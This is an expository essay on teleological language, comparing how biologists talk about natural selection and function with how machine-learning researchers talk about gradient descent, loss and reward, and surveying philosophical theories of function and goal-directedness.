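# Teleological language about evolution and training processes, and when it misleads

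## Natural selection, gradient descent and the sentences in dispute

Teleological language describes or explains a thing by an end, purpose or goal that it serves. Phrases such as "in order to" and "for the sake of" are typical of it. The practice goes back to Plato and Aristotle, though the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" only in 1728, according to *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, a paper on the teaching of biology. Biologists talk in this way about evolution and about the organisms that evolve. Researchers in machine learning talk in this way about training procedures and about the models that come out of them. Most of them would add, if pressed, that they do not mean it literally. It is often unclear, however, what they do mean, and a conclusion about how an organism or a model will behave can depend on exactly that. Five sentences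 can stand for the rest:

- Evolution wants fitness.
- The gene wants copies of itself.
- The heart is for pumping blood.
- Gradient descent aims at low loss.
- The model wants reward.

The sentences in dispute differ in how literally people mean them. "The heart is for pumping blood" is ordinary physiology, and few people hear a metaphor in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) quotes a similar line that William Harvey wrote in 1616. Hardly anyone believes that a gene literally wants anything. But some people who say "the model wants reward" mean it literally, and whether they are right depends partly on what goes on inside trained models.

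### Selection without a seeker

Natural selection requires that individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), that offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and that some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ (differential reproduction). Biologists define a type's fitness as its expected reproductive success in a given environment.

Suppose that 10,000 bacteria live on a sugar and that 100 of them, or 1%, carry a variant that lets them digest it slightly faster. Let the relative fitness of the carriers be 1.1 and that of the others 1.0, so that carriers leave 110 descendants for every 100 that the same number of non-carriers leave. If p is the carriers' share of the population, their share one generation later is

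p′ = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1.0(1 − p)).

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers therefore grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. Carriers make up about 2.6% of the population after 10 generations, 9% after 24, half after 48 and 99% after 96.

The carriers' share in each generation depends only on their share in the previous one and on the two fitness values. One bacterium digests sugar and divides, while its neighbour digests the same sugar more slowly and divides later. The bacteria, the variant and the population don't seek anything at any step, even though a graph of the carriers' share climbs towards 100% as if something were drawing it there. The calculation leaves out luck, which hardly matters with 100 carriers, but a single new carrier with the same 10% advantage would more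 often than not leave no lasting line of descendants.

In causal terms, "evolution wants fitness" means roughly that heritable variants with higher fitness tend to become more common. This does not imply that the average fitness of a population must rise, which is a separate question with a more complicated answer.

### Training as repeated small corrections

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that scores the network's errors on training data, with lower scores for smaller errors. They then run a procedure that changes the parameters little by little. The basic procedure is gradient descent, and its rule is short:

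w ← w − η∇L(w).

Here w is the list of parameters and L(w) is the loss they produce. The gradient, ∇L(w), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest from w. The minus sign makes the step go in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that scales the step.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which starts at 0, with loss (w − 3)² and η = 0.1. The slope at 0 is −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The slope there is −4.8, so the second step moves w to 1.08 and the loss falls to about 3.69. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. Saying that w is heading for 3 is a natural and harmless way to describe this path, but the computer that applies the rule needs only the slope at the current value of w. It does not compare possible destinations or look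 ahead.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with a right answer, and the loss measures how far the model's output falls short of it. Language models begin training with a version of this in which the right answer is the next word (or fragment of a word) in an existing text. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that word. If the probability is 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the word becomes a little more probable in that context, then the procedure repeats with other text.

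Reinforcement learning does not require a correct answer for the model to copy. The model produces an action or a piece of text, and a person, a program or another model scores that output with a number called the reward. In the simplest methods, the reward multiplies the parameter change that would make the action more probable, so a reward of 2 produces twice the change of a reward of 1, and a negative reward makes the action less probable. Many methods first subtract an average reward, so that only better-than-usual actions become more probable. The reward is a factor in an update, although the word suggests something the model receives and enjoys. The update rule does not settle whether a trained model also comes to represent reward and pursue it.

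Natural selection and gradient descent can both build complicated, effective structure through many small steps without foresight. They differ in two ways that matter for teleological language. Selection changes the proportions of variants in a population, whereas gradient descent changes one set of parameters. People also choose the loss, but nobody chose fitness as something for organisms to increase. The engineers behind most training runs want the loss to fall, usually because they want a useful model. Someone who says that gradient descent aims at low loss may only be reporting the engineers' aim, in which case the sentence is true and doesn't imply that the algorithm itself has a goal.

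### Function, goal, desire, agency

Goal words are used to make at least four different claims. Each is stronger than the last because it requires more mechanisms to be currently at work in the thing described.

The weakest claim is about function, or what a part is for. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) repeats a comparison between the heart and the sun from a textbook by Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths. Biologists count pumping blood as the heart's function and its beating sound as a by-product. The sun warms the planets and makes life on Earth possible, but neither is its function. An account of function has to explain these differences. Most philosophers also want it to allow for failure, so that a heart too damaged to pump is still supposed to pump. One influential view is that function comes from a history of selection. On any view, saying that the heart has a function does not imply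 that it has a mind.

A claim that something has a goal is a claim about how it behaves. A goal-directed system tends to reach some end state from varied starting points and despite disturbance, as a mammal's body returns to about 37 °C after being heated or cooled. Something can have a function without being goal-directed. The spines of a cactus have the function of keeping animals from eating it, but a spine does not adjust what it does to reach any end state.

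Desire requires more than goal-directed behaviour. To desire something is, roughly, to have an inner state that represents an outcome and, together with beliefs, moves one to bring it about. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen is goal-directed in a modest sense, but biologists can explain its swimming by receptors and chemical signals without supposing that it believes there is oxygen ahead.

Agency, in the demanding sense, is the ability to choose among possible actions to get what one wants. Veit observes that biologists should find talk of agents more controversial than talk of purposes, because it implies choice as well as purpose. Instead, he finds that biologists who avoid the word "purpose" write freely about strategies and interests.

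Not everyone uses "agent" so strictly. In *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goal-directedness in biology and elsewhere, an agent is any system with the capacity to promote its goals, and the term can cover a cell, a person or a social group. *Biological agency*, a paper critical of the recent enthusiasm for the concept, treats agency as a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that every organism has, with or without a nervous system. By these definitions, agency is close to goal-directedness and requires much less than desire does. These definitions are legitimate, but an argument that a cell is an agent in this broad sense does not support the claim that it wants something. An argument about a trained model can fail in the same way.

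"The heart is for pumping blood" is a claim about function and doesn't have to be anything more. "Gradient descent aims at low loss" is phrased as a claim about a goal. The three sentences with "wants" are phrased as claims about desire, though a biologist who says that a gene wants copies of itself is usually making a much weaker claim about which genes become common.

### The process and its product

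A second question about any such sentence is what it treats as an agent. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, made a distinction between two types of "agential thinking" central to his 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He uses "agential thinking" to mean describing an entity or process as if it chose means to reach a goal. Wilson's review, which has the same title as the book, sets out the two types. Type 1 applies agential thinking to the products of natural selection, above all organisms. A biologist may treat a cactus as an agent whose goal is to survive and whose spines are its strategy. Type 2 applies it to natural selection itself, as when people speak of Mother Nature choosing the best traits and discarding the rest.

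Okasha holds that type 1 is often justified, provided the organism's traits evolved because they serve a single overall goal, which he calls unity of purpose. He thinks type 2 often overreaches and leads to confusion. Every biologist knows that selection has no mind. The further objection, as Veit explains it, is that picturing selection as an agent encourages people to think of a directed process that leads to ever higher fitness and to perfectly adapted organisms. The bacterial arithmetic gives no reason to expect selection to do as well as an agent might if it had pursued fitness for three billion years.

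Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, a separate essay on the book, sides with Okasha but cites the philosopher Hannah Rubin for a defence of type 2 thinking, and allows that it may help learners. Type 2 thinking is also very hard to avoid. In *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, an interview published by the physicist Sean Carroll, Okasha himself describes natural selection as "choosing individual variants in a population". This is unlikely to mislead anyone, because he immediately adds that the bearers of fitter variants survive better. Such shorthand does no harm when the speaker can restate it literally if asked.

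Okasha wrote about evolution, but his distinction also applies to training. "Gradient descent aims at low loss" is type 2, like "evolution wants fitness", because both are about the process. "The model wants reward" is type 1, because it is about what training produces. "The gene wants copies of itself" is also type 1, because Okasha counts genes among the evolved entities that biologists treat as agents, though he is more cautious about genes than about organisms. "The heart is for pumping blood" is neither type, because it doesn't attribute choice to anything.

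The division matters most when someone infers from "training aims at low loss" that the trained model will want low loss. In causal terms, the premise is that an update rule repeatedly moved the parameters in a direction that locally lowered the loss. The conclusion is about what the finished model represents and pursues. It could be true, but the premise describes no desire that the model could inherit, so the conclusion needs separate evidence or argument about the kinds of inner workings such updates tend to produce. The same is true of inferring what people want from what evolution "wants".

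### What Darwin changed

Before Darwin, sentences about what organs are for could be read literally. William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) argued that living things have useful parts because an intelligent Creator designed them for their uses, and that no other cause would suffice. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) described how heritable variation and the struggle for life could together produce the appearance of design without a designer.

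People have disagreed ever since about whether Darwin ended teleology or explained it. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, recount that the American botanist Asa Gray praised Darwin in 1874 for bringing natural science back to teleology, and that Darwin replied that this especially pleased him. The biologist Michael Ghiselin later insisted that Darwin had got rid of teleology and that his purposive metaphors were irrelevant to his meaning. The historian James Lennox counts Darwin as a teleologist because he relied on usefulness and purpose in his research. Karl Marx wrote in 1861 that Darwin had both dealt teleology a death blow and explained its rational meaning empirically.

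Much of this dispute is about what "teleology" means. Darwin's theory does without teleology if the word requires a mind that foresees the end, or a future state that causes a present one. But if teleology only means explaining why a trait exists by citing what it does, Darwin kept it and supplied the mechanism. For example, hearts pumped blood in earlier animals, those animals left descendants, and the descendants have hearts. Each cause comes before its effect. Some of the disagreement is substantive, though. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg, whom Veit discusses, thinks that physics rules out purposes everywhere, including in human thought, and no definition of teleology will settle his disagreement with those who think Darwin made purposes respectable.

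Darwin's theory did not end the idea that evolution as a whole has a direction. Dresow and Love report that in the decades after his death, confidence in natural selection declined and theories of directed evolution gained ground. The philosopher Henri Bergson wrote of a vital impulse, the *élan vital*, behind the history of life. These writers meant literally that the process itself had a direction.

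By the middle of the twentieth century, such theories had made many biologists wary of any word that implied a goal. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained that his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. In 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe the turtle's behaviour as directed at an end without a "commitment to Aristotelian teleology". By this he meant the idea that the end itself brings the behaviour about, though Dresow and Love point out that Aristotle held no such view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the proposal to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, whose founders had argued in 1943 that purposive behaviour is behaviour controlled by feedback.

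Pittendrigh applied his word to organisms and their parts, not to evolution, because he tied end-directedness to organization and a population is not organized the way a living body is. Ernst Mayr, who took up the word in the 1960s, was stricter and reserved it for processes that run on a program, such as the genetic program he saw behind a bird's migration. Both men thus separated product from process long before Okasha labeled the distinction. The term was popular for a time and then faded. Dresow and Love think that biologists can now manage without it, because philosophers have since shown that an explanation can cite a trait's effects without implying that later events cause earlier ones. They also complain that biologists and philosophers still have no agreed account of what makes a system goal-directed, a problem that a new word could not solve.

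## Functions that come from a history of selection

Pumping is the heart's function, and its thumping noise is a by-product. If someone had designed the heart, the designer's intention would explain this difference, but nobody did. The most widely held view is that the heart's history explains it.

### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Many later accounts start from a formula that the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed in "Functions" (1973). On his analysis, "the function of X is Z" means that

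- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Under Wright's formula, the heart's function is to pump blood because two conditions hold: animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of the hearts' being there. Thumping is also a consequence, but it is not a function because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts. Oxygen is in the blood because it binds to haemoglobin, but the binding is how it gets there, not a consequence of its being there, so the formula correctly excludes binding as its function. The formula also covers artefacts, such as a can opener that is in the kitchen drawer because it opens cans.

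Christopher Boorse showed in "Wright on Functions" (1976) that Wright's formula is too broad, because it accepts any effect that happens to keep its own cause in place. In his example, a scientist builds a laser with a hose that carries chlorine gas. He notices a leak in the hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. Both of Wright's conditions hold, yet nobody would say that the leak is for releasing gas.

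### Selected effects

The usual remedy is to be stricter about the word "because". Philosophers generally credit it to Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, working independently in the early 1980s. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough version of Millikan's definition. A thing has F as a "proper function" if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that did F, and if it exists partly because they did F. Pumping is a proper function of hearts, since there are hearts today partly because ancestral hearts pumped. Releasing gas is not a proper function of the leak in the hose, because the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks that released gas.

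Millikan also assigns "derived" functions to new things made by a device whose function is to make such things. A chameleon's skin pattern can be for camouflage even if no chameleon has shown that pattern before, because the mechanism that produced it is for producing camouflage.

Neander's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes, is narrower and covers only physiology. A part's function is any effect through which parts of its type contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their reproductive success, including effects on relatives) and so caused selection of the genotype responsible for the part. Such an effect is called a selected-effect function.

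Wright often appears as a forerunner of these theories, but Millikan denies that his analysis overlaps with hers. He refused to read "X is there because it does Z" as a statement about what earlier Xs had done, and she complains that he never explained how a thing's present effect could account for its present existence. This problem doesn't arise if what past hearts did explains why present hearts exist.

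People can easily overstate what such a history explains. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes. According to the leading theory, stripes deter biting flies, so zebras with stripes left more descendants. Garson thinks this explains why stripes occur among zebras at all, but he doubts that it explains why a particular zebra has them, which depends on its parents' genes and its own development. A trait also does not have to be common to have a function. About 1% of male ruffs, a wading bird, look like females, and their unusual features have functions even though selection may keep these males rare.

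Some versions of the theory also require the selection to be recent. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs once used for flying, but flippers are not for flying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selection can continue after every member of a species has a trait, because it keeps removing new harmful mutations.

One objection is that William Harvey explained the heart's function in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection, so he cannot have meant anything about selection. Millikan replies that she is defining what functions are, rather than what people have in mind when they use the word. Similarly, the water Harvey drank was H₂O, although he could not have known it. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, thinks it a mistake to rest the theory on that reply. She defends the theory as an analysis of modern biologists' concept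 of function, and Harvey's ignorance of selection is no evidence about what they mean.

### Accident and malfunction

On this theory, a trait's functions are the effects that helped keep the trait in existence, and its other effects are accidents. Hearts that pumped better kept more animals alive, so pumping is a function of the heart. The thumping sound is a by-product of pumping. A doctor may save a patient's life by listening to it through a stethoscope, but that benefit is too new and too rare to have shaped hearts.

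Defining functions by their history of selection also allows for malfunction. According to Garson, a trait's history determines whether it has a function, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts whose pumping kept their lineages going, so its failure to pump is a malfunction.

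Millikan's main argument for looking to history is that theories based on present abilities handle such failures badly. Defining a part's function as what parts of that kind typically do doesn't work, because the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate and is still a mating display. Resemblance to things that work is no better a criterion. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on an entirely new principle may resemble no earlier can opener, open no cans, and still be a can opener.

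Philosophers often call functions "normative" because of this, but the word can mislead. Saying that a heart is supposed to pump compares it with a standard set by its ancestry, and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Selection can also give a part a function that harms the organism's neighbours, or one that the organism would rather not have.

### Functions without history

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the idea that a thing's function explains why it is there, except when somebody put it there for a reason. The upright part of a sundial, for example, is there because someone wanted its shadow to tell the time. Cummins criticizes earlier philosophers who tried to deduce the presence of hearts from the fact that blood circulates. The deduction fails because an artificial pump would circulate the blood just as well.

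Cummins then changes the story so that an ancient building collapses and a stone happens to lodge upright in a mosaic floor, where its shadow marks the hours. Local people have told the time by it for centuries. The stone has a function, but it is not there because it casts a shadow. Nobody put hearts or chlorophyll in place either. In Cummins's view, their functions explain how the larger system does what it does, as the heart's pumping explains circulation.

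A causal-role function is a part's contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, whatever the part's history. This account fits much of what physiologists and engineers do when they take a system apart to see how it works. But the function they assign to a part depends on which capacity they are trying to explain. The heart's thumping has a causal role in an analysis of how a doctor detects a faulty valve by ear. Millikan points out that clouds arguably have the function of making rain in an analysis of the water cycle. She accepts that clouds function as rain-makers but denies that they have a purpose.

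Malfunction is harder for Cummins's account to explain. He holds that anything that functions as a pump must be able to pump, so a heart that can no longer pump no longer has that function. Some of his allies reply that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction, and others equate malfunction with working in a statistically unusual way. Epidemics are a problem for the statistical reply, because if most members of a species have the same damaged organ, the way it works is no longer unusual.

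Cummins did not think that natural selection rescued the older view. In a later paper, *Neo-teleology*, he argues that the doctrine that traits spread because of their functions trivializes natural selection. He is partly right, because selection mostly works on slightly different hearts, all of which pump, so the fact that hearts pump cannot explain why one design replaced another. But mutations also produce hearts that pump badly or not at all, and animals with such hearts die early, which is part of the reason pumping hearts persist. "The heart is for pumping" summarizes that part of the history, but it does not explain how hearts first arose or why mammalian hearts have four chambers.

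The two accounts can also work together. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, proposes that a trait's proper functions are the causal roles it had in making ancestral organisms fit. A biologist would first analyse how those organisms survived and reproduced, as Cummins recommends, and then ask which contributions played a part in selection. Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once people say whether they are asking how a thing works or why it is there. Saying "the heart is for pumping" raises two questions about purpose, why there are hearts and what a failing heart fails to do, and only the selected-effect account answers both.

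### Selection among things that do not reproduce

Millikan and Neander tie functions mainly to things that produce copies, a restriction Garson thinks is arbitrary. Neurons do not have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, and he argues that this is enough to give them functions. Similarly, when an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father, and so keeps that cry and drops the others, the cry has acquired a new function. On Garson's generalized theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or retention in a population. The extension matters for anything that changes during a single lifetime, and it bears on whether the parts of a trained neural network can have functions.

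Critics objected with the example of rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness leads to differential retention. But nobody thinks that hardness is for resisting erosion, or that a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes doesn't affect the others. Neander then imagined a pile of rocks that do affect each other because they grind together. Garson added the requirement that each member of a population interact with many others, and critics responded with rocks rolling down a mountain or turning in a tumbler, where each rock hits many others.

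Garson's latest answer is that the members of a population must affect one another's prospects by using shared resources. Two mice that run for the same food pellet meet this condition. Rocks in a tumbler fail it because, although they damage one another, they don't use up anything another rock needs. The amendment also excludes Boorse's leak, which persists because of its effect but doesn't belong to a population of leaks sharing a resource. It does look ad hoc, and Garson concedes that an earlier version did too. He replies that requiring copying doesn't solve the problem either, since clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection with copying, and nobody thinks that a crystal that fails to split is defective.

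### The toy with the green balls

All selected-effect theories assume that selection can favour a trait for one of its effects and not for another that always accompanies it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this assumption in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Discs with holes divide the tube into levels, and each disc has smaller holes than the one above. When the child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls, and only those, are green.

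The balls at the bottom are small and green, and the two descriptions pick out exactly the same balls. But they got there because they are small. Sober says there was selection *for* smallness and selection *of* green balls. "Selection for" refers to the property that caused the success, while "selection of" refers to whatever was retained, along with all its other properties.

Repainting the balls shows the difference between selection for a property and selection of the things that have it. A small ball painted red still falls through and a large ball painted green stays at the top, because the toy sorts by size and not by color. We can imagine the same test for the heart. An animal whose heart pumped silently would live, and one whose heart thumped without pumping would die, so there was selection for pumping but only selection of thumping hearts.

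### Fodor's challenge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that natural selection cannot support this distinction. Their argument starts from traits that always occur together. In the Arctic, every polar bear that was white also matched its surroundings, so the record of which bears lived and which died is the same whichever property one names. A breeder could select for whiteness and not for matching, because a breeder has a reason in mind. A law of nature that linked one of the properties to success would also settle which one was selected for. But natural selection has no mind, and they deny that there are laws of selection, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the setting. They conclude that there is no fact about what a trait was selected for, and that the theory of natural selection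 cannot explain why organisms have the traits they have.

Sober replied in the same year that selection for a property depends on what caused some organisms to do better than others, and that these causes are distinct whether or not a mind distinguishes them. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar argument. The toy shows why this is convincing, since its maker's intentions play no part in which balls fit through the holes, and a grating of fallen branches in a stream would sort pebbles in the same way.

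The demand for a law of selection is also too strong. Striking a match can cause it to light even though no law links striking with lighting in every setting, since a wet match may not light. Similarly, seals would have spotted white bears sooner on brown ground, so what helped the bears was matching their surroundings. This is true because of facts about light and seals' eyes, which ordinary physics and physiology cover. Biologists may sometimes be unable to find out which of two linked properties made the difference, but there is still a fact about which one did.

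Fodor's worry still applies to some extent when the two properties are not alternatives. The heart contracts, which moves blood and so supplies the tissues with oxygen. All three made a difference to survival, so the paint-pot test does not distinguish among them.

### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most such things were flies or other food, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. Long before his book on Darwin, Fodor argued that the history of selection fits two descriptions equally well. The frog's visual mechanism may be for detecting flies, or for detecting small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake under the first description, but under the second its eyes have worked perfectly and it has merely been unlucky.

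The causal test helps here more than Fodor allowed, because it applies separately to what triggers the snapping and to how the snapping benefits frogs. If the flies had been just as nourishing but large and pale, frogs would not have snapped at them, so looking small and dark explains the snapping. If the flies had looked the same but contained no nourishment, frogs would have snapped at them and starved, so being food explains why the snapping helped frogs survive.

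Philosophers who think the frog's inner signal has a single content disagree about which step in the process determines it. Millikan looks to the system that uses the signal. The tongue and muscles could feed the frog in the usual way only when the signal coincided with food, so in her view the signal means that there is frog food. Neander looks to what the visual system responds to, so she favours the content "something small, dark and moving". She also objected that Millikan's reasoning leads to absurdly detailed contents, because an infected fly, or a fly with a crow beside it, does the frog no good either. Millikan answers that the frog's eyes never received information about infections or crows, so they cannot have had the function of responding to them.

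There is less to dispute when the claims are only about function. The visual mechanism can be for detecting small, dark, moving things and thereby for getting food, just as the heart can be for contracting and for supplying oxygen. But the history of selection doesn't justify choosing whichever description suits an argument and treating it as *the* function. If a conclusion holds under the description "food" but fails under "small, dark and moving", it needs support beyond the claim about function.

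### New traits and accidental people

The selected-effect theory also has trouble with useful traits that have only just appeared. The first bacterium with an enzyme variant that digests sugar slightly faster benefits from it immediately. But because no ancestor had that variant, the theory implies that the extra speed has no function until selection has acted on it. This sounds odd to anyone who thinks that being useful is enough to give a trait a function.

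Defenders of the theory can accept the oddity. The mutation did not occur because it would be useful, so in the first bacterium the usefulness doesn't explain why the enzyme is there. The enzyme's speed has a causal role immediately. It gains a selected-effect function later, once descendants carry the variant because it helped their ancestors, though there is no exact generation at which this happens. Other philosophers, including John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, define function by a trait's present tendency to promote survival. On that definition the first enzyme has a function immediately, but the function no longer explains how the trait came to be there.

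Swampman is a more extreme case of the same problem. In Donald Davidson's 1987 story, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson. The copy has an organ that looks and acts like a heart, but because the copy has no ancestors, Millikan's account implies that the organ is not for pumping. She accepts this and compares the organ to fool's gold, which looks like gold but has the wrong inner nature. In the real world, nothing as complex as a person has ever arisen without the right sort of history, so working parts are an excellent sign of functions, though they are not what functions consist in.

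That answer is easier to accept for hearts than for thoughts. Millikan and others use selected effects to explain what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another, a project known as teleosemantics. *What really lives in the swamp* describes the resulting difficulty: Swampman could consider a change of career and give thoughtful answers to questions about it, yet he has no selection history to give his thoughts content. Many philosophers regard the comparison with scientific definitions as a conclusive reply, while others think a theory is wrong if it leaves Swampman without thoughts. The second group can still accept the selected-effect account of the heart, as long as they deny that it also settles what a creature thinks or wants. On Garson's version, Swampman would not lack functions for long, since some of his neurons would presumably soon outlast others because of what they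 did, and would then have functions.

### What a function claim leaves open

If the selected-effect theory is right, "the heart is for pumping blood" is literally true because, over a long history, pumping blood helped organisms survive and reproduce. It does not follow that natural selection was trying to produce pumps. The discs in Sober's toy select for smallness without aiming at small balls, and "selection for pumping" likewise means only that pumping was a cause of this success.

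A trait's function also doesn't imply anything about what its bearer wants. A cactus has parts with functions but has no desires. When a creature does have desires, they may have little to do with the effects that selection favoured. Paul Pietroski illustrated this in 1992 with an invented species, the kimu, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts. The kimu are colour-blind, but a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy being in it. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise, so they are away from the valley when predators called snorf hunt there at dawn. The mutation spreads solely because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf.

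Pietroski holds that the kimu want to see something red and have no thoughts about snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents a place free of snorf, which he counts against the theory. The selected effect is the same on both views, so they disagree about a further question, how desires get their content. Planting red flowers in the valley and watching where the kimu went at dawn would give better evidence of what they wanted than any account of why the mutation spread.

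## What makes a process directed at a goal

A stag's antlers have a function but no goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that only something that happens, such as a migration or the healing of a wound, can be directed at a goal. Natural selection and gradient descent both happen, so "aims at" could be literally true of them. Whether it is true depends on what makes something goal-directed, and philosophers and biologists have given several incompatible answers.

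### The plankton and the lamp

Attracting mates is both the function and the goal of a bird's dance. Larry Wright, in the 1973 paper that contains his formula for functions, described a behaviour whose function and goal differ. Some freshwater plankton swim up and down over the course of a day. An experimenter with a lamp can show that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant, and Wright took constant light to be the goal. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen levels vary with sunlight.

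Okasha thinks Wright had the biology wrong but was right that a behavior's goal and its function can differ. Light is the main cue for the plankton's swimming, but the benefit is unlikely to be oxygen. The leading hypothesis is that swimming this way helps them avoid predators. If so, avoiding predators is the selected-effect function, and constant light is only correlated with it. In a tank with a lamp and no predators, the plankton would presumably still follow the light.

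Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of achieving the goal. Okasha is less convinced, because achieving the goal would then also have helped the animal survive. Both effects would be candidates for the function, just as contracting and supplying oxygen are both candidates for the heart's function.

### Ends in minds and ends in programs

On the intentional view, a process is directed at a goal when a mental representation of that goal causes the behaviour that leads to it. Someone who walks to the post office to send a letter, for example, has the goal in mind before setting out. Because the intention comes before the walk, the view doesn't require a future event to cause an earlier one.

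Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, objected in 1977 that the intentional view covers too little, since a tadpole turns into a frog without intending to. Andrew Woodfield had tried to include such cases by counting any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting, but Nagel saw no useful resemblance between a tadpole's genes and a desire. On the intentional view, neither natural selection nor gradient descent has a goal, although the engineers who start a training run do.

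Ernst Mayr held that a program, rather than a mind, can direct a process toward a goal. An evolved program contains instructions for reaching an end point, and the process stops when it reaches that point. For example, a salmon swims to the stream where it hatched and stops there because of instructions that existed before the journey. Mayr allowed that learning can modify some programs.

Nagel replied that the knee reflex is as programmed as anything in the body, yet has no goal. He also complained that nobody can see the program, so people must judge by behaviour which processes have goals. Okasha rejects the second complaint because how we recognize a thing is separate from what makes it that thing. He objects instead that genomes are not much like programs. Which genes are active often depends on conditions outside the genome, and Mayr's account gives the genes a privileged role that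 modern biology doesn't support.

*Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) points out that no program guides evolution, so on Mayr's view natural selection has no goal. Gradient descent does run on a program, in the sense of the word that Mayr borrowed, and McShea thinks the view extends easily to computers. If the code halts training once the loss is below 0.01, the program specifies an end and the process stops on reaching it. If the code instead halts training after 10,000 steps, it does so whether or not the loss is low. But it would be odd if such an unimportant line of code determined whether the process aims at low loss.

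### Correcting errors

The founders of cybernetics looked for goals in behaviour. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their idea to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour teleological if the gap between a thing's present state and some final state controls what it does next. Engineers call this negative feedback, and a torpedo uses it to steer towards its target. A clock lacks it, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose, because its movement has no final state to approach. A snake's strike at a frog also lacks feedback, since the strike is over before the snake could see that the frog had moved.

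Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed what Nagel called the system-property view, which uses two tests for whether a system is directed at a goal. A system shows *plasticity* if it can reach the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. It shows *persistence* if it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise push it off course. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90%. If it rises too high, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it falls too low, the muscles release water into the blood.

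Tugby's *Teleology* sets out Nagel's fuller definition of a goal-directed system. We describe a system by the states of its parts and pick the state that might be its goal. Then we change one part enough that the system would leave that state if the other parts stayed the same. If the other parts change in a way that brings the system back, it is directed at that state. Nagel did not say how many such disturbances a system must be able to correct, and he allowed that systems can be goal-directed to different degrees.

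### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl passes both tests. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it returns if someone flicks it away. Hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get there or has a goal in any interesting sense.

Nagel's remedy was a condition he took from Sommerhoff and called "orthogonality". The variables that govern the system must be independent, so that any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so one depends on the other only because of how somebody connected them. The marble doesn't meet the condition, because the laws of motion fix both the displacing force and the restoring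 force.

This leaves unclear which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries six readings and finds counterexamples to all of them. If any two variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If there must be two independent *restoring* forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet under its bob still counts. Requiring the two restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet case, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the restoring force excludes nearly everything Nagel wanted to include, since a working governor matches the restoring force to the disturbance.

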